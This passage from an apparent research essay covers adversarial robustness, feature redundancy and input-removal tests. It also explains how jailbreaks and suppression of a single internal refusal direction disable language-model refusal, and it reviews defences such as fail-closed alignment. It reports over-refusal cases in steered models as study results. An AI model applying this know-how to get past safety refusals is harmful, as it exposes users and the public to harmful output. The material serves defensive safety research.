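where a larger $\rho$ favours security and a smaller one favours sparsity. On the PDF files, the mixture was more secure than a standard support vector machine even though its weights were less even. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't remove them without risking damage to the file, and the evenness score doesn't distinguish between additions and removals.

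### How a dense change overturns many weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case in which spreading gives very high accuracy but almost no robustness to dense changes. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

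With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, each has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06. This is tiny compared with the natural variation in the weak features, but it is enough to move their means from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because reversing it would take a shift of more than 1.

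No other way of combining the features avoids the problem. An attacked input with a correct strong feature and reversed weak ones looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must give both inputs the same answer, although their labels differ.

Only 5% of ordinary inputs have a wrong strong feature, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can fail on at most a fifth of them. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs whose strong feature is correct. These make up 95% of attacked inputs, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's ordinary error rate is at most $\delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

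Adversarial training leads to this classifier. At each step, it finds the most damaging allowed change to a training example and trains the model on the altered example. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature in a linear support vector machine to zero. This happens because each unit of positive weight on a weak feature adds $\eta$ on average to the score for the correct label but lets the attacker subtract $2\eta$.

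This suggests a rough rule that, if an attacker can shift each feature by $\varepsilon$, a feature is worth using only if its average push towards the correct label is larger than $\varepsilon$. Tsipras and colleagues found this pattern in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation with the label, while ordinary training used even very weakly correlated ones. Ordinary training on just a few of the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did.

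However, a classifier that follows only the strong feature fails against sparse changes, as the log-odds alarm did. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that no classifier can resist both attacks in this setting. Suppose the strong feature points to positive and the weak ones point to negative. The input could be a positive example after a dense change or a negative example after a sparse one, so either answer is wrong in one case. Accuracy averaged over the two attacks can't exceed 50%, which a classifier could achieve by always giving the same answer.

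### Dense changes to deep networks

Networks trained on real images show a similar trade-off, although real images don't divide neatly into one strong feature and thousands of weak ones. Tsipras and colleagues' standard network was 92.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, but its accuracy fell to zero when an attacker could shift every pixel value by about 3% of its range. Adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack to 41.9%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photos to 79.6%. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes this trade-off as hard to handle.

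Networks trained against dense changes also seem to rely on fewer features. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training against small changes to every pixel concentrates a network's sensitivity on fewer pixels. An ordinary weight penalty did not have this effect, and neither did training against changes of limited Euclidean length, which is what the rule for linear models would suggest. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarial training makes small artificial networks drop more features, although the changes it trained against were limited in Euclidean length.

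But making a deep network resist dense changes doesn't necessarily weaken it against sparse ones. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds that successful attacks generally had to alter more pixels after adversarial training. Ordinary networks may be so fragile that training can improve both kinds of robustness, at least up to a point.

### Does removing features help?

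If weak features are a liability, a designer could remove them before training. Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023), in *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*, tried this on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images in ten categories of clothing. They first trained a small network on all 784 pixels. For each category, they used an optimisation program to find a few pixels that could make this network most confident when the rest were black. They combined these into a set of 50 pixels, spread over the four quarters of the image, and trained a new network on those alone.

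For each of 100 test images, Zhao and colleagues calculated the smallest limit on per-pixel changes that would still let an attacker produce a randomly chosen wrong label. Cutting the inputs from 784 pixels to an optimised selection of 50 raised this limit by an average of 89%, while accuracy fell from 87.5% to 79.6%. The average is over each image's percentage rise, so a few very large rises could account for much of it. Choosing 50 pixels at random gave nearly the same accuracy, 78.8%, which shows how redundant the pixels are, but they measured robustness only for the optimised selection.

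Removing features can backfire when an attacker can replace one with another. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) studied spammers who swap a suspicious word for a synonym or misspell it. If removing features leaves a filter that checks for "money" but not "cash", a spammer can write "cash" and make the same offer undetected. In image classification, by contrast, a removed pixel can no longer affect the decision.

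Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of spam filter on between 5 and 1,000 words, then simulated a spammer with a limited number of attempts and a limited willingness to alter the message. Without an attack, the error rate stopped falling after a certain number of words. Under attack, the best filters tended to use more words than that, despite the greater risk of overfitting. The number of words mattered more when the spammer could substitute similar words. A second method, which they trained directly against simulated spammers, also used more features as the spammers got more attempts.

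They also tried grouping interchangeable words into a single feature, so that "money" and its misspellings count as the same evidence. On one collection of emails this often beat earlier defences against adversaries, but on another it did relatively poorly. Grouping reduces the number of features while still covering every known substitute, but it only works if the designer can list those substitutes in advance.

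### When the data change

Extra features can also reduce robustness without an attacker. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift* by removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 photos. They split each image into patterns of different frequencies and kept only the lower half in each direction, or a quarter of all the patterns. They describe the difference as barely perceptible to people.

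They then trained three standard types of image network on either the original or the filtered photos and tested each on both. The full version of the study, *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020), gives these accuracies:

| Network | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on filtered | Trained on filtered, tested on originals | Trained on filtered, tested on filtered |
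|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4% | 61.4% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 47.0% | 85.5% | 84.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 27.5% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

The broad patterns alone were enough for 85% to 90% accuracy, but the networks trained on original photos also depended on fine detail, so removing it changed many of their decisions. The networks trained on filtered photos had learned without fine detail, so restoring it barely affected them. On the original photos, they were three to five percentage points less accurate than the networks trained on those photos.

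This is evidence against only some forms of spreading. A network that could recognise objects from the broad patterns alone when the fine detail was missing would have passed the test. These networks didn't learn to do that from redundant data, because they had always received both kinds of information together. The researchers suggest that adding high-frequency noise during training would probably work as well as filtering, but would need more training and tuning. They note that some redundant features, such as an object's position or the lighting, are harder to filter out.

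In another experiment, a network trained on a mixture of photos with only low frequencies and photos with only high frequencies reached 86.6% accuracy on the former and 57.3% on the latter. After 30 more passes through the low-frequency photos alone, its accuracy on the high-frequency ones fell to 10.0%, which is chance. Training on both again restored that accuracy. Later training can therefore remove a model's ability to use alternative evidence if the new examples don't contain that evidence.

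### Features that fail together

Averaging many features makes a decision more reliable only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose $n$ features have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors has a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big)$$

The average of $m$ independent errors would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent features:

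$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten features with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth $10/5.5$, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2 here. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a hundred features are worth only about nine independent ones.

Agreement among the alarm's nine weak sensors can be misleading. Each is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote is right 73.3% of the time if their errors are independent. If a shared fault makes all nine give the same reading half the time, and that reading is also right 60% of the time, the correlation between their errors is 0.5 and the majority is right only 66.7% of the time.

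The effect on unanimous decisions is much larger. With independent errors, the nine sensors rarely all agree, but when they do, they are wrong only 2.5% of the time. With the shared fault, they all agree about half the time and are wrong in 40% of those cases, so a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence.

Correlated failure is also a worry for AI safety techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failure, would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

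### What an overseer needs to know first

Before spreading a model's evidence, an overseer needs to know how many features one action or event could alter, and by how much. Spreading makes sense if an attacker can reach only a few sensors. If a change in lighting or a new scanner could shift every input, the overseer should compare the likely shift with how strongly each feature indicates the label. A feature weaker than the shift may do more harm than good. If attackers can substitute one feature for another, the overseer also needs to know which features are interchangeable.

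Knowing which features share a cause is equally important, and the training data may not show this. In the pneumonia example, the metal token and the image's brightness could both be useful cues in the original hospitals and both fail in a new one. To find such shared failures, the overseer needs examples from different settings and knowledge of where the features come from.

An overseer who can't predict the threat could train a model against several kinds of change at once, but Tramèr and Boneh found that this usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each one separately. A combination of two models that each resist a different attack may resist neither attack.

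Their attempt to defend against three kinds of change to handwritten digits also shows how a defence can look better than it is. The attacks used in training followed the model's gradients to find damaging changes, and the model learned to make those gradients uninformative instead of becoming robust. It was only 52% accurate against attacks that didn't use gradients. An overseer therefore has to test the model with attacks other than those used to train it.

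## Can a language model's refusal of harmful requests rest on several internal features?

Most of the examples so far concern input features such as pixels, words and sensor readings, but a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests also depends on internal features. In 2024, researchers found that in many models a single internal feature largely determined whether the model refused. Anything that suppresses this feature can disable refusal, just as tampering with the strong sensor defeats the log-odds alarm. Several newer methods therefore suppress it deliberately while training the model to refuse, so that the model has to learn another way to refuse. Input dropout is an older, less targeted form of this idea.

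### The refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, and the further an activation lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present.

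Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for a set of harmful requests and for a set of harmless ones, then took the difference:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gave a candidate for each layer and token position they examined, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models answer many harmful requests they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

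*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reproduced the result on four models. Suppressing the direction lowered the refusal rate from 92–99% to 2–6%, while suppressing a random direction changed nothing.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, seem to work partly by weakening the same signal. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) compared activations with and without four kinds of jailbreak. All four moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and restoring the signal to its usual level made the attacks largely ineffective. Developers can therefore imitate many attacks during training by suppressing one signal, without searching for the attack prompts.

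### Several features can be present without being sufficient

Later studies found more than one refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering a model along them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

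A model with several refusal features can still stop refusing when one is suppressed, if the others depend on it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found that refusal tends to fail in this way. In four ordinary chat models, suppressing one direction raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%.

They call such models fail-open, a term from engineering. An electric lock is fail-open if it unlocks when the power fails and fail-closed if it stays locked. For refusal to be fail-closed, some features must be able to produce it when others are suppressed. Adding a feature while the model processes a harmless request shows whether that feature can trigger refusal. To learn whether the remaining features are enough to produce refusal, researchers must suppress some features while the model processes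 harmful requests.

Models may already contain the information needed for a second route to refusal. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. Similarly, the networks trained on paired digits and vehicles contained components that responded to the vehicle even though their answers ignored it.

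### Suppressing one direction during training

Yu and colleagues' method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), computes a new refusal direction every four training steps from small samples of harmful and harmless requests. It removes this direction from the activations on some of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. On harmless requests, it leaves the activations unchanged and trains the model to answer helpfully. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

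When the researchers suppressed the refusal direction in the finished models, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 10.4% of harmful requests, compared with 53.3% before training. The rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% for Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% for Gemma-7B. Training on the same refusals without removing the direction resulted in rates of 50.8% for Llama-3-8B, 70.0% for Mistral-7B and 44.2% for Gemma-7B. Removing the direction during training therefore accounted for most of the reduction in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but only about a third in Gemma-7B.

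Some jailbreaks still worked, often by switching the conversation to another language or slang. Such text was quite different from the harmless requests used to compute the direction. These results may also be hard to reproduce. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably match its reported performance.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepRefusal, which computes one direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, the method removes that direction at random layers and tokens, which makes it the closest of these methods to dropout. It selects each layer with probability $p$, then each token within a selected layer with the same probability. With $p = 0.5$, it removes the direction at about a quarter of all layer and token combinations. It also trains the model to return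 to refusing after the beginning of a harmful answer.

On Llama-2-7B, suppressing the original direction produced harmful answers to 90.4% of requests before training and none afterwards. But when Xie and colleagues computed a new direction from the trained model and suppressed that, the rate was 36.9%. Training had shifted much of the original direction's role to the new one. On Llama-3-8B, the rate when suppressing the new direction was only 0.2%.

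The amount of suppression during training also matters. In a separate comparison on Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful answers under suppression was 73.5% with $p = 0.3$, 3.3% with $p = 0.5$ and zero with $p = 1$. However, with $p = 1$ the model refused 49.5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 28.5% with $p = 0.5$. Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, but found the resulting directions unstable, and the rate of harmful answers under suppression was 75.8%.

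### Fail-closed alignment, step by step

A model trained without one direction can simply switch to another. If training then suppresses only the second, the model can go back to the first. Coalson and Hong's method prevents this by suppressing every direction it has found so far:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model. The search starts from the difference between average activations and adjusts it until adding the direction triggers refusal and removing it prevents refusal.
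2. Add this direction to the list, and build a projection that removes all the listed directions from an activation.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests with the projection switched on. Also train it on 4,700 harmless requests with the projection switched off, keeping its answers close to the original model's.
4. Repeat the process ten times, then keep the version that gives the fewest harmful answers on a separate set of 50 harmful requests under several attacks.

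If $Q_k$ is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the first $k$ refusal directions, the projection replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - Q_kQ_k^{\top}h$$

Removing the directions one after another gives the same result as projecting them out jointly only if they are perpendicular. For example, let $h = (3, 2, 1)$ and the directions be $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$. Removing the first leaves $(0, 2, 1)$. Removing the second from that leaves $(-1, 1, 1)$, which again has a component along the first direction. The joint projection leaves $(0, 0, 1)$, which has no component along either.

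The training loss has two parts:

$$-\log P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmful request, directions removed}) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{new})$$

The first part is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability without using the listed directions. The second part measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's on harmless requests. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the main tests. The harmless requests included 200 that only look dangerous, which discourages the model from refusing any request that contains a suspicious word.

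Each new direction must be linearly independent of the earlier ones, but two directions on the list could still be nearly parallel. A candidate of length 1 passes if its component outside the span of the earlier directions is longer than 0.00001. The case that refusal has become redundant therefore depends on what happens when researchers suppress the directions.

### Results on five models and six attacks

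Coalson and Hong tested the method on five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, against six kinds of jailbreak. Some attacks adapted their wording to each model, while others used fixed templates or rephrased the request. An automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful. The table averages the results over all five models. Its last column gives equal weight to ordinary requests and to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

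| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 28.4% | 95.4% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 88.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 77.6% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 76.9% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4.5% | 70.5% |
| Refusal training with recovery examples | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The best competing method, latent adversarial training, searches for the change to the activations that most encourages a harmful answer and trains the model to resist it. The gap of 0.44 percentage points between it and fail-closed alignment was not statistically significant (adjusted $p = 0.051$). Fail-closed alignment has a clearer advantage in refusing fewer harmless requests. However, on the 50 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, it still lowered the average share answered from 92.4% in the original models to 79.6%.

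The averages also hide some failures. One attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma2-9B, down from 82%, while latent adversarial training reduced it to zero. Having several routes to refusal also doesn't help much if a single kind of interference defeats them all. The six main attacks succeeded on the fail-closed version of Llama3-8B only 0.5% of the time on average, but the model gave harmful answers in 83.5% to 87.5% of cases when an attacker could control the beginning of its reply.

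### What is left when all ten directions are suppressed?

When Coalson and Hong added each of the ten directions in Llama3-8B separately, five made the model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests, and three of those made it refuse more than 90%. Suppressing all ten together on harmful requests raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%.

They compared this with a version of the training that suppressed only the newest direction in each round. That version also produced five directions that made the model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests. But suppressing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers to 97%. The model had learned several features that could trigger refusal, but had no effective way to refuse without them.

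The 1% result is strong evidence that refusal no longer depends on the listed directions, but the test is close to the condition the model was trained for, since the last round of training removed the same ten directions. Searching the finished model for a new direction is a harder test. In Llama3-8B, suppressing the one direction this search found raised the rate of harmful answers to 17%, which is far below the original model's 93% but higher than the rate from removing the ten training directions. In the other three models tested this way, the rate was at most 1.5%.

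The first five directions were two to three times as active on harmful requests as on harmless ones. Jailbreaks weakened them by 10% to 58%, so some of the signal always remained. But each attack weakened all five, so their failures were correlated and they give less protection than five independent safeguards would.

The last five directions were nearly inactive, even on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds of training pushed refusal into other mechanisms, such as nonlinear operations, which methods that look for linear directions don't capture. They didn't identify these mechanisms, but something other than the ten directions must be producing the refusals that remain when all ten are suppressed. The newly found direction suggests that part of this remaining mechanism is still linear, at least in Llama3-8B.

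Fail-closed training made the model's refusal more robust but harder to oversee. In an ordinary chat model, someone monitoring the refusal direction can see the signal drop when a jailbreak takes effect. After fail-closed training, they could monitor all ten known directions and still miss part of what makes the model refuse. If the model began refusing legitimate medical questions, the cause would also be harder to find.

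The researchers found a similar change in neurons, the individual units of the network. They removed neurons that seemed important for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. In three of the four original models, this could raise the rate of harmful answers to at least 85% while accuracy on general tasks fell by less than 8%. In the models trained with their method, accuracy typically fell by about 19% before the rate of harmful answers exceeded 85%. Refusal had become harder to separate from the model's other abilities, which protects it from tampering but also makes it harder to study or adjust on its own.

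Self-repair, in which the rest of a language model compensates for a missing part, also complicates removal tests. If the model still refuses after a removal, that doesn't prove the backup was active beforehand.

Training against a fixed measure of an internal feature can also make the measure misleading. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* trained models that lacked a refusal mechanism, using linear probes that detect harmful content. When the probe stayed fixed, training moved the activations across its decision boundary, but the models' answers remained largely harmful. The harmful feature was still linearly encoded, so a new probe could have found it. Fail-closed training has a different aim, but this result is another reason to search for directions again after training instead of relying on the old ones.

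### Other ways that training changes refusal

Other kinds of training besides suppressing refusal directions also affect how concentrated refusal is. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this concentration partly to the repetitive wording of refusals. Training pushes the model's final activation towards the output vector for the first word of the desired answer. If nearly every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", nearly all these examples push in the same direction.

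Labunets measures this with the stable rank, a rough count of how many directions carry most of a signal. For the first tokens of the refusals in a training set, it equals

$$\frac{1}{\text{share of refusals with the most common first token}}$$

This measure is 1 if every refusal begins the same way and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. In the model that Labunets studied, the activations associated with refusal had a stable rank of about 1 to 3.

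Labunets then trained copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, with between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals. With more varied openings, the stable rank rose and suppressing a single direction reduced refusal less. Varying the wording of the training data would be an easy way to spread refusal across features, but the experiment used one model with a billion parameters and did not test suppressing several directions together. Labunets doesn't expect varied wording to be a complete defence.

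Training against jailbreak prompts can make a model more robust without spreading refusal across several features. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked Mistral-7B through training that keeps generating new attacks. At two early checkpoints, none of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, but the model also refused every safe prompt in a test of excessive refusal. At the first of these checkpoints, it gave no useful answer to any of 60 harmless requests.

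By step 500, the model had become more helpful, refusing only 22.8% of the safe prompts, but less secure, with attacks adapted to that version succeeding up to 61.3% of the time. The best direction for controlling refusal had moved from a late layer to the first one. The effective rank, another estimate of how many directions share a signal, stayed near 1.24 throughout, so refusal had moved without spreading across more directions.

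Suppressing directions can increase refusal instead of weakening it. When Lan and colleagues suppressed the three main directions at the selected layer at step 500, refusal of safe prompts rose to 96.8%. They found no evidence of separate backup routes. To show that such routes exist, they say, the model would have to keep refusing harmful requests after losing one route while remaining useful on harmless ones.

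*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can also move the refusal signal to a different layer or token position. A model can also come to depend less on the measured direction even if nobody suppresses that direction during training. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained models on programming, German summaries and science questions, mixing the same 500 safety examples into each task. One version learned to reproduce the supplied answers to these examples, while another learned to match the original model's output scores on them, a technique called distillation.

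On Llama-3-8B, suppressing the refusal direction removed only 6% of refusals after training on the supplied answers, compared with 71% after distillation. The model trained on the supplied answers also gave fewer harmful answers than the distilled model (1.2% against 4.9%), but it refused more safe prompts in one test (24.9% against 4.5%). The difference was smaller on Mistral-7B, where suppression removed 19% of refusals after training on the supplied answers and 32% after distillation.

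Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed each direction at one fixed layer. The 6% figure could therefore mean that refusal had spread over several features, or that it had moved to a single direction they didn't measure. To find out which, they would need to search the trained model again for refusal directions and check whether it still refuses when they suppress the ones they find.

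## Are such a model's reasons easier to test by removing inputs?

A general way to test a suspected reason for a model's decision is to remove it and see whether the decision changes. Researchers do this when they suppress a refusal direction and check whether the model still refuses. An overseer can do the same with inputs. If covering the hospital's metal token changes the pneumonia detector's answer, the token presumably mattered. But this assumes that the model reacts to the loss of the token and not to whatever covers it, and a model trained only on complete inputs may react to both.

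### Missingness bias

Part of a photo can't simply be deleted the way a word can, because most image networks need a complete grid of pixels. Researchers therefore fill the removed area with black, grey, noise or a blur. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photo of a flatworm and gave it to ResNet-50, a standard image network. Depending on which patches were missing, the network labelled the photo "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". It was wrong whether they removed the most important patches, the least important ones or a random selection.

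The same thing happened across 10,000 photos from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. As more patches went black, the network more often chose one of a few classes, such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. Once a quarter of each image was black, the network's wrong answers had little to do with what remained. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

The bias also makes attribution methods that remove parts of the input less reliable. LIME, one of the best known, repeatedly switches regions of an image on and off and scores each region by its effect on the prediction. When the researchers ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different colours filling the removed regions, the top regions for any two colours agreed hardly more than random choices would. When they then removed the top-ranked regions, the label changed no more often than when they removed random ones, because removing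 almost any region changed it.

Vision transformers can avoid the problem because they split an image into patches and process each patch as a separate token, much as a language model processes words. Researchers can therefore remove a patch by leaving out its token. In these tests, the transformer's answer usually stayed the same when large parts of the image were missing, and the LIME explanations of its answers were clearly better than the alternatives.

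Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches blacked out, which is input dropout applied to patches. Its answers then changed much less when patches were removed, and its own explanations did better than random ones and those of other networks. This is probably because randomly placed black patches don't predict the label, so training doesn't teach the network to respond to them.

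This is the most direct evidence that training with deletions makes a model's reasons easier to check. But an overseer's deletions are rarely random. If the overseer cuts out exactly the dog, the hole still has the dog's shape, and training on random squares may not teach a network to ignore that shape.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, had already measured how much of the drop in accuracy comes from unfamiliar inputs. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photo with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on full photos fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on the altered photos reached 63.5%. So about 63 points of the 76-point drop came from unfamiliarity and 13 from lost information.

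They turned this into a test of attribution methods, remove-and-retrain. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by their estimated importance, replaces the top-ranked share, and trains new networks on the result. The better the ranking, the faster accuracy should fall as that share grows. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy estimates, clearly did better than random.

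A small artificial dataset shows why the researchers thought retraining was necessary. Only 4 of its 16 features were informative, and they ranked those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 uninformative features.

The retrained networks are not the one in use, so they show an overseer how much information the remaining pixels contain, which may differ from what the deployed model relied on. The test also takes a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks for each setting. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the test's scores have a persistent bias related to blurriness. Training a model with deletions from the start avoids the first two problems, because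 the overseer can test the deployed model without retraining.

Redundancy remains a problem. Hooker and colleagues warn that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone, and this affects models with spread evidence most. Suppose all ten sensors in the equally weighted alarm report a fault, for a score of 10. Silencing any one of them lowers the score to 9, and the alarm still reports a fault, so testing the sensors one at a time would make it seem that none of them matters. Even in the log-odds alarm, silencing the strong sensor only lowers the score from 8.25 to 3.65, which is still enough to report a fault. An overseer therefore has to remove features in groups or check which features are enough on their own to produce the same output.

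### Overinterpretation

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, took the second approach. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of features that keeps the model's confidence in its decision above a chosen threshold when everything else is masked. If $x_S$ is the input with only the features in $S$ visible, and $f$ is the model's confidence in the class, the condition is

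$$f(x_S) \ge \tau$$

and removing any more features from $S$ would break it. In the log-odds alarm with a threshold of 95%, the strong sensor is a sufficient subset by itself, because it gives 99% confidence. Any eight agreeing weak sensors are another, at 96%, while seven fall just short.

An image has too many subsets of pixels to check them all, so the method starts with the full image and masks one pixel at a time. At each step, it tests every remaining pixel and masks the one whose removal lowers the model's confidence least. Once every pixel is masked, it restores them in reverse order until confidence reaches the threshold.

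On CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough, on average, for 99% confidence. In a second test, the researchers kept only the last 5% of pixels to be masked in each image, about 51 out of 1,024. A ResNet18 trained on full photos classified these scattered pixels with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% on full photos, and was slightly more confident on the scattered pixels. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 10%, which is chance.

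People struggled to classify the same images. Four volunteers classified 100 photos that the networks had got right with high confidence. The volunteers were correct 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. On full photos, people get about 94% right.

The subsets for ImageNet photos were larger but often left out the object. The sufficient pixels for a pizza were mostly on the table and the edge of the plate, and those for a traffic light were in the sky. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a model finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person. A network trained to resist small, dense changes had the same problem.

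They argue that the dots are real statistical patterns in the data. New networks trained only on the chosen 5% of pixels reached 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, compared with 51.3% for networks trained on random pixels. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the first network's prediction determines which pixels are kept. Their arrangement may therefore reveal the class, and a new network could learn to use that arrangement to classify images.

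Missingness bias is another worry, since the original networks had never seen a mostly blank image. The search tries many masks and keeps those that preserve confidence, so it may find patterns that work only because the rest of the image is blank. When the researchers gave one ResNet18's subsets to another trained the same way, accuracy was only 25.8%. They infer that the two networks rely on different signals, but differences in how they handle blank images could produce the same result. A subset that is sufficient for a decision isn't necessarily what produced the decision on the full photo.

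### Does a larger subset mean better reasons?

Carter and colleagues tried two ways of reducing overinterpretation. They used input dropout, which deletes a random 20% of the pixels in both training and testing, and they averaged the outputs of five separately trained networks. Both methods made the sufficient subsets larger. The table gives ResNet18's accuracy on the standard test photos, on versions with corruptions such as noise and blur, and on 2,000 new photos that other researchers collected in a similar way to the originals.

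| Version | Standard photos | Corrupted photos | Further photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 95.2% | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| One network with input dropout | 94.2% | 80.4% | 86.3% |
| Average of five networks | 96.1% | 77.0% | 90.3% |

Input dropout made the network more robust to corruption but lowered its ordinary accuracy by about one point. Accuracy on the further photos fell by 2.6 points, and by 5.2 for another type of network, VGG16. If dropout had mainly replaced accidental cues with sensible ones, we would expect accuracy on new photos to improve. Averaging helped on all three sets.

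The argument that larger subsets mean better reasons rests on the human test, in which people recognised more when they saw more pixels. That would be true of almost any picture, so the test doesn't show that the extra pixels in a dropout-trained network's subset belong to the object.

Subset size also depends on how confident a model is, even when its decisions don't change. Suppose every sensor in the equally weighted alarm has weight 1 and the model converts its score to a probability with the logistic function. Three agreeing sensors are then enough for 95% confidence. Halving all the weights changes no decision but raises that number to six. Similarly, when the researchers rescaled VGG16's confidence to match its accuracy, its average subset grew from 2.2% to 8.3% of the image, although the number of test photos reaching the 99% threshold fell from 9,048 to 23.

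Dropout may therefore have enlarged the subsets partly by making the network less confident. Deleting pixels at test time could also enlarge them, because a subset must then withstand the random loss of a fifth of its pixels.

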